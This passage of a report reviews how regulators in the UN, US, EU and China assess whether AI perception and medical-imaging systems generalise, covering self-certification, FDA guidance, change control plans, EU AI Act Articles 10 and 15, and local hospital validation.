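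Manufacturers will have to show that their system performs at least as well as a competent human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. Their evidence must include track tests, trials on real roads, and simulations they have shown to be credible. They must also pass audits of their safety management, record safety-relevant data, and monitor and report on performance after release.

The requirements apply to the whole driving system, so a manufacturer can meet them without stating an error rate for the perception model. In March, the co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the requirements rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

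Much will depend on how authorities judge the safety case. Experts are drafting a guide to what counts as evidence, to help authorities apply the rules consistently. The guide may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the regulation may be in force for weeks before the guide is final.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

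ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Vehicle regulations are binding, but they work differently in Europe and North America.

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. The EU's approval system incorporates regulations made under the 1958 treaty (European Commission, 2025). An authority can therefore refuse a car because its safety case is weak, but the reliability of its approval depends on how well it judges evidence that the manufacturer has mostly produced.

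In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. These standards contain no test for a perception model. The closest is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. As issued, it requires new cars from September 2029 to brake for a test vehicle and pedestrian dummies on a track. The track tests cover the whole braking system, and developers know the dummies and scenarios in advance, so a pass gives little evidence that a car will brake for people who look or move differently from the dummies.

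Tesla's Cybercab shows how the American system works. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that it meets all applicable standards and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). It is examining the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that certain standards do not apply. Passing the audit would be little evidence that the car recognises pedestrians well, because the standards do not cover that. NHTSA can still investigate and seek a recall if the car proves unsafe on the road.

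The UN vote could lead to a national performance standard in the United States. The country supported the regulation, and its representative said in January that it intended to publish the draft for public comment. A country that votes for a regulation under the 1998 treaty must put it through its own rule-making process but does not have to adopt it. Until NHTSA completes such a rule, manufacturers will continue to self-certify without a national performance standard.

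China has gone further towards fixed tests by drafting a binding national standard that includes standardised test scenarios and sets safety baselines for different levels of automation. According to 王 (2026) in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, the text was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026.

### Should a standard set a number?

None of these documents gives a figure for adequate generalisation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the tolerable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that existing standards do not provide a way to do this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and hand back to a driver in others. If the error rate is arbitrary, a model can meet it and still be unsafe.

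Defenders of the standards reply that the right figure depends on the function and its ODD. Suppose a detector misses one stop sign in 100. If the car also has a map that shows 99% of stop signs, and the two fail independently, it misses one sign in 10,000, a hundredth as many as a car with the same detector and no map. Any single limit on the detector would be needlessly strict for the car with the map or far too lax for the car without it. The same problem arises with the UN rules on a larger scale. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated-vehicle safety, describes them in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) as technology-neutral and independent of the use.

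This is a good argument against one threshold for all perception models. It is much weaker against numbers for a particular function. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, already contains one. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision, subject to some conditions, whenever the time to collision exceeds

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. At 12 m/s, this comes to 1.35 seconds. The formula says how the car must behave and leaves the developer to work out how quickly and reliably the perception model must detect the other vehicle.

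A standard could also set the method without setting the threshold. It could require developers to publish how they derived the permitted error rate from the tolerable harm, to count independent encounters instead of frames, and to report the result at a set confidence level. These requirements would apply to any function. They would have exposed the missing figure in the stop-sign example, and they would let an authority compare manufacturers that chose different limits.

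Fixed scenarios like China's make comparison even easier, but manufacturers can tune their cars to a published test, as they can to any test set they use repeatedly. An authority could reduce this problem by publishing the conditions and pass mark but keeping the test scenes secret, and replacing the scenes once manufacturers have seen them.

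## What do medical-device regulators and the EU AI Act require?

Software that reads medical scans may be used in hospitals whose patients and scanners differ from those in its training data. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most such software before it goes on sale. Manufacturers usually get clearance by showing that the software is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which often requires no new clinical trial. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most medical devices that use AI. From August 2028, these devices must also comply with the EU AI Act.

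### What the FDA asks about test data

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Under these principles, developers should keep test data independent of training data, and check whether shared patients, sites or imaging methods connect the two. Removing duplicate images is not enough, because the sets are still not independent if the training set contains a patient's January scan and the test set contains the same patient's March scan. Data should also represent the intended patients, and tests should reproduce clinically relevant conditions.

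The FDA issued more detailed draft guidance in January 2025. It recommends managing safety over a product's whole life, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025). For imaging devices, the FDA wants independent test data from several clinical sites, with separate results for patient groups and types of scanner. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* adds that the agency increasingly expects developers to monitor performance after release for problems such as drift.

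Reporting results separately for each make of scanner requires a lot of data. Suppose a test set includes 100 patients with a collapsed lung, spread evenly over five makes. A device that finds 90% of cases on four makes and 75% on the fifth would be expected to find 18 out of 20 on each of the four and 15 out of 20 on the fifth. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance even if the device worked equally well on all five.

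The January 2025 guidance was still a draft when the FDA planned its work for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources allow. Even final guidance does not bind manufacturers, but a company that doesn't follow it has to persuade reviewers another way.

### Updating a cleared model

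A manufacturer that retrains a cleared model may need a new FDA review, which discourages it from fixing weaknesses. If the FDA approves a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

The law firm Knobbe Martens describes a plan as a record of the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will assess them. It has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain a lung-nodule detector on images from new makes of scanner, and release each update only if it passes a set test. Using the same detector to look for broken ribs would be a new purpose, so the plan would not cover it.

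The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

A plan's value depends on its release test. If each update may be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the version before it, a detector that started at 90% sensitivity could fall to 85% after five updates without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the originally cleared version prevents this. Like any retrained model, each update also needs fresh test images and its own results, broken down by scanner.

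### The evidence behind cleared devices

The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance, which lets researchers check what testing manufacturers reported. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020. The manufacturers of 126 devices reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the evaluation. The manufacturers of 93 devices reported no test at more than one site. Manufacturers reported considering performance in demographic subgroups in only 17 of the studies.

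A larger survey found somewhat more prospective studies but large gaps elsewhere. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The summaries described a clinical performance study for 505. Of those studies, 41 were prospective and 12 randomised, while 145 gave results by sex and 117 by age group.

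These figures cover only what manufacturers disclosed publicly, and the FDA may have seen more. But a hospital choosing a device has only the public summary and whatever the salesperson provides, so an unreported test at a second site doesn't help it. A large retrospective test at ten new hospitals can reveal more about generalisation than a small prospective test at the hospital that supplied the training data. Prospective studies are better at showing what happens once staff act on the device's output.

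Checks in hospitals have had mixed results. Voter, Meram and colleagues (2021) ran a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain on 3,605 head scans at one American institution. It found 92.3% of the bleeds and correctly cleared 97.7% of the scans without one. It performed well on these unseen patients, but about one alert in five was false, and it was less accurate for people who had previously had neurosurgery.

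At another hospital, the proportion of false alerts could be much higher even if the detector worked equally well. Suppose only 2% of scans there show a bleed. Out of 1,000 scans, the detector would find about 18 of the 20 bleeds and raise about 23 false alarms, so more than half of its alerts would be wrong. The hospital could predict this from the detector's sensitivity and specificity only if it also knew how common bleeds were among its own patients.

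*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023), a British study, tested a commercial AI product on the records of 55,916 women from one regional screening programme. With its threshold set in advance, the product would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, compared with the 5% recalled by the programme's own staff. Adjusting the threshold to local data reduced the product's rate to 13%. That rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, so each version of the machines' software needed its own threshold.

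The upgrade is a covariate shift that a multi-site test before approval could have missed completely, because the new version may not have existed yet.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act reserves most of its technical requirements for "high-risk" systems. Stand-alone systems are high-risk if their use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in recruitment, education and law enforcement. AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment under its own law. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this second rule covers the vast majority of AI medical devices. The exceptions are mainly low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves.

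The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended these rules in July 2026. Under the amendment, AI that only adds convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This would normally exempt software that books scanner appointments, but it might not exempt software that decides which scans a radiologist reads first, because a mistake could delay treatment for a stroke.

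The amendments also postponed the high-risk requirements, which had been due to apply in August 2026 for stand-alone uses and August 2027 for AI in products.

| System | How the requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need third-party assessment | Directly, alongside medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through machinery law, which the European Commission must amend | 2 August 2028 |
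| Aircraft and road vehicles | Through future aviation and vehicle rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account | No fixed date for the rules |

The difference comes from Annex I of the Act. Products listed in Section A, such as medical devices and toys, must meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B covers aviation, vehicles and, since July 2026, machinery. For these products, lawmakers are meant to write equivalent requirements into each sector's own rules, as EASA has begun to do. A tumour detector will therefore have to satisfy Articles 10 and 15 of the Act, while a car's pedestrian detector will not, even though both are neural networks that find objects in images.

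A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore buy a scan reader in 2030 that nobody has assessed against the AI Act. This exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to avoid improving an old model, because a significant redesign would end the exemption.

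### Should medical devices leave the high-risk regime?

Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B during the negotiations over the 2026 amendments, but the final text left them in Section A. They may still move under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025), a wider reform of medical-device law. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to support removing overlapping AI requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants the Commission to write rules specifically for AI devices. The full Parliament is due to vote in mid-December, and negotiations with the member states would follow.

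MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that a company selling cancer-detection software already has to prove the software's clinical validity and monitor it after sale. The association believes a separate assessment of the AI would repeat that work without making patients safer.

Health Action International, a campaign group, replies in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that the Act was designed to fit into the existing device assessment, so removing devices from it would simplify little. The group is also concerned that hospitals would no longer have to monitor AI and train staff. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, also warns against removing devices from the Act in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Its members earn money from testing, and MedTech Europe's members would save money on testing if devices were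 removed.

Which side is right depends on whether device law sets the same data requirements as the AI Act. Where it does, MedTech Europe is right that a second check adds little, but the 2026 amendments already address this overlap by requiring the Commission to specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements can be limited because device law gives equal protection. Removing requirements that device law does not match would leave a gap until the Commission wrote replacements.

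### Articles 10 and 15

*Article 10* of the EU AI Act comes closest to a requirement on distribution shift. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A company that trains on images from university hospitals and sells to rural clinics with older scanners would have to consider that difference. Developers must also identify gaps in their data and work out how to fill them.

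The EU AI Act gives developers an incentive to collect data from the setting where a system will be used. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, regulators should presume that a system trained and tested on such data meets the corresponding data requirement. This presumption depends on where the data came from, not on how well the model performed on them, so a developer could use data from the right clinics and still produce a poor detector.

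*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup.

Article 15 contains no thresholds and does not specify which data the stated accuracy must come from. The developers of the pneumonia network described earlier could have declared an AUC of 0.931 from the hospitals that supplied its training data or 0.815 from a new one, so a buyer needs to know which kind of figure is in the instructions.

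The article also separates problems by cause. A scan blurred by patient movement is a robustness problem, while a scan that an attacker has altered to fool the model is a cybersecurity problem. EASA puts both under robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

### Standards that do not exist yet

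The Act leaves the technical tests to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Companies can use other methods but must justify them.

Delays to these standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), the Spanish AI regulator's guide for companies, lists the draft prEN 18229-2 as the future standard for accuracy and robustness. The guide has no legal force, but it connects robustness to generalisation more clearly than Article 15 does. It says robustness should preserve a system's accuracy on inputs from its domain that were in neither the training nor the validation set.

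AESIA also notes that robustness tests are usually local, so a result for one image does not extend to others. The formal proofs that EASA considers promising are local too. The AESIA guide suggests running many robustness tests, but they would all start from images the engineer already has.

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of assessment methods, Part 2 covers formal proofs, and Part 3 is still in development. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) call Part 1 highly generic and doubt that one more part can supply enough detail for every use. They quote Part 1's definition of robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No system that reads medical scans could meet that definition, because it could not perform well on a blank image or one that doesn't show the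 patient.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness means little until the developer states which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which change it has to withstand ("robustness to what"). Both depend on the use. A filter that selects safe videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop looking for thieves may accept false alerts to miss fewer thieves. In medical imaging, the relevant changes include the scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose.

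For the British mammography software, a useful requirement might be that after an upgrade to the imaging machines, the recall rate rises by no more than one percentage point and the share of cancers detected falls by no more than two. A tester could check these limits, unlike a requirement that performance be "appropriate", and the software would clearly have failed the one on recall rate.

One proposal for producing requirements like this is to have general standards for terms and principles, with specialised standards for each field. A shared, regularly updated collection of tests would support both, and companies could suggest additions. This would make requirements more precise, but tests for known changes do not protect against a change that nobody has thought of. Companies might also suggest tests they know their products pass, so someone independent would have to decide which tests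 count.

### Local validation or one central approval?

A central regulator can reject a bad device before it reaches any patient, and can demand more data than one hospital has. If a hospital sees ten cases of a rare fracture in a year and the software finds all ten, the software could still be missing up to 26% of such fractures, at 95% confidence. If a manufacturer collects 300 independent cases from 30 hospitals and the software finds them all, that limit falls to about 1%.

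The regulator cannot test a device on every hospital's scanners and patients, or on next year's software upgrade. Local testing can find a badly chosen threshold or a scanner that the software handles poorly. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that a model's success at one outside hospital is weak evidence that it will work at the next, so each hospital should test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. The American College of Radiology also encourages local testing and monitoring, and runs a registry in which hospitals can compare results.

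Local testing takes a lot of expert time because someone has to label the scans correctly. If 5% of scans show the disease, a hospital needs about 2,000 scans to get 100 positive ones. At five minutes a scan, an expert would spend 167 hours labelling them, and 500 hospitals doing the same would need more than 83,000 hours. Each hospital would then know the model's sensitivity on its own scans to within about six percentage points, which is enough to notice a fall from 90% to 75% but not to 87%.

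Small hospitals would find local validation hardest, and they may also differ most from the sites that supplied the training data. If regulators made validation compulsory, these hospitals might have to do without useful software, but if it were optional, the patients most exposed to distribution shift might get the least protection. Manufacturers could reduce the burden by supplying a testing kit and paying for the labels, though they would then be helping to evaluate their own products.

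An easier first check is to count how many scans the software flags. If it normally flags 13 in 100 and this triples after an upgrade, staff could notice on the first day without labelling any images. The count is much less useful for detecting missed disease. If 5% of scans are positive, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70% would mean only one fewer flag per 100 scans, which staff would probably take for normal variation.
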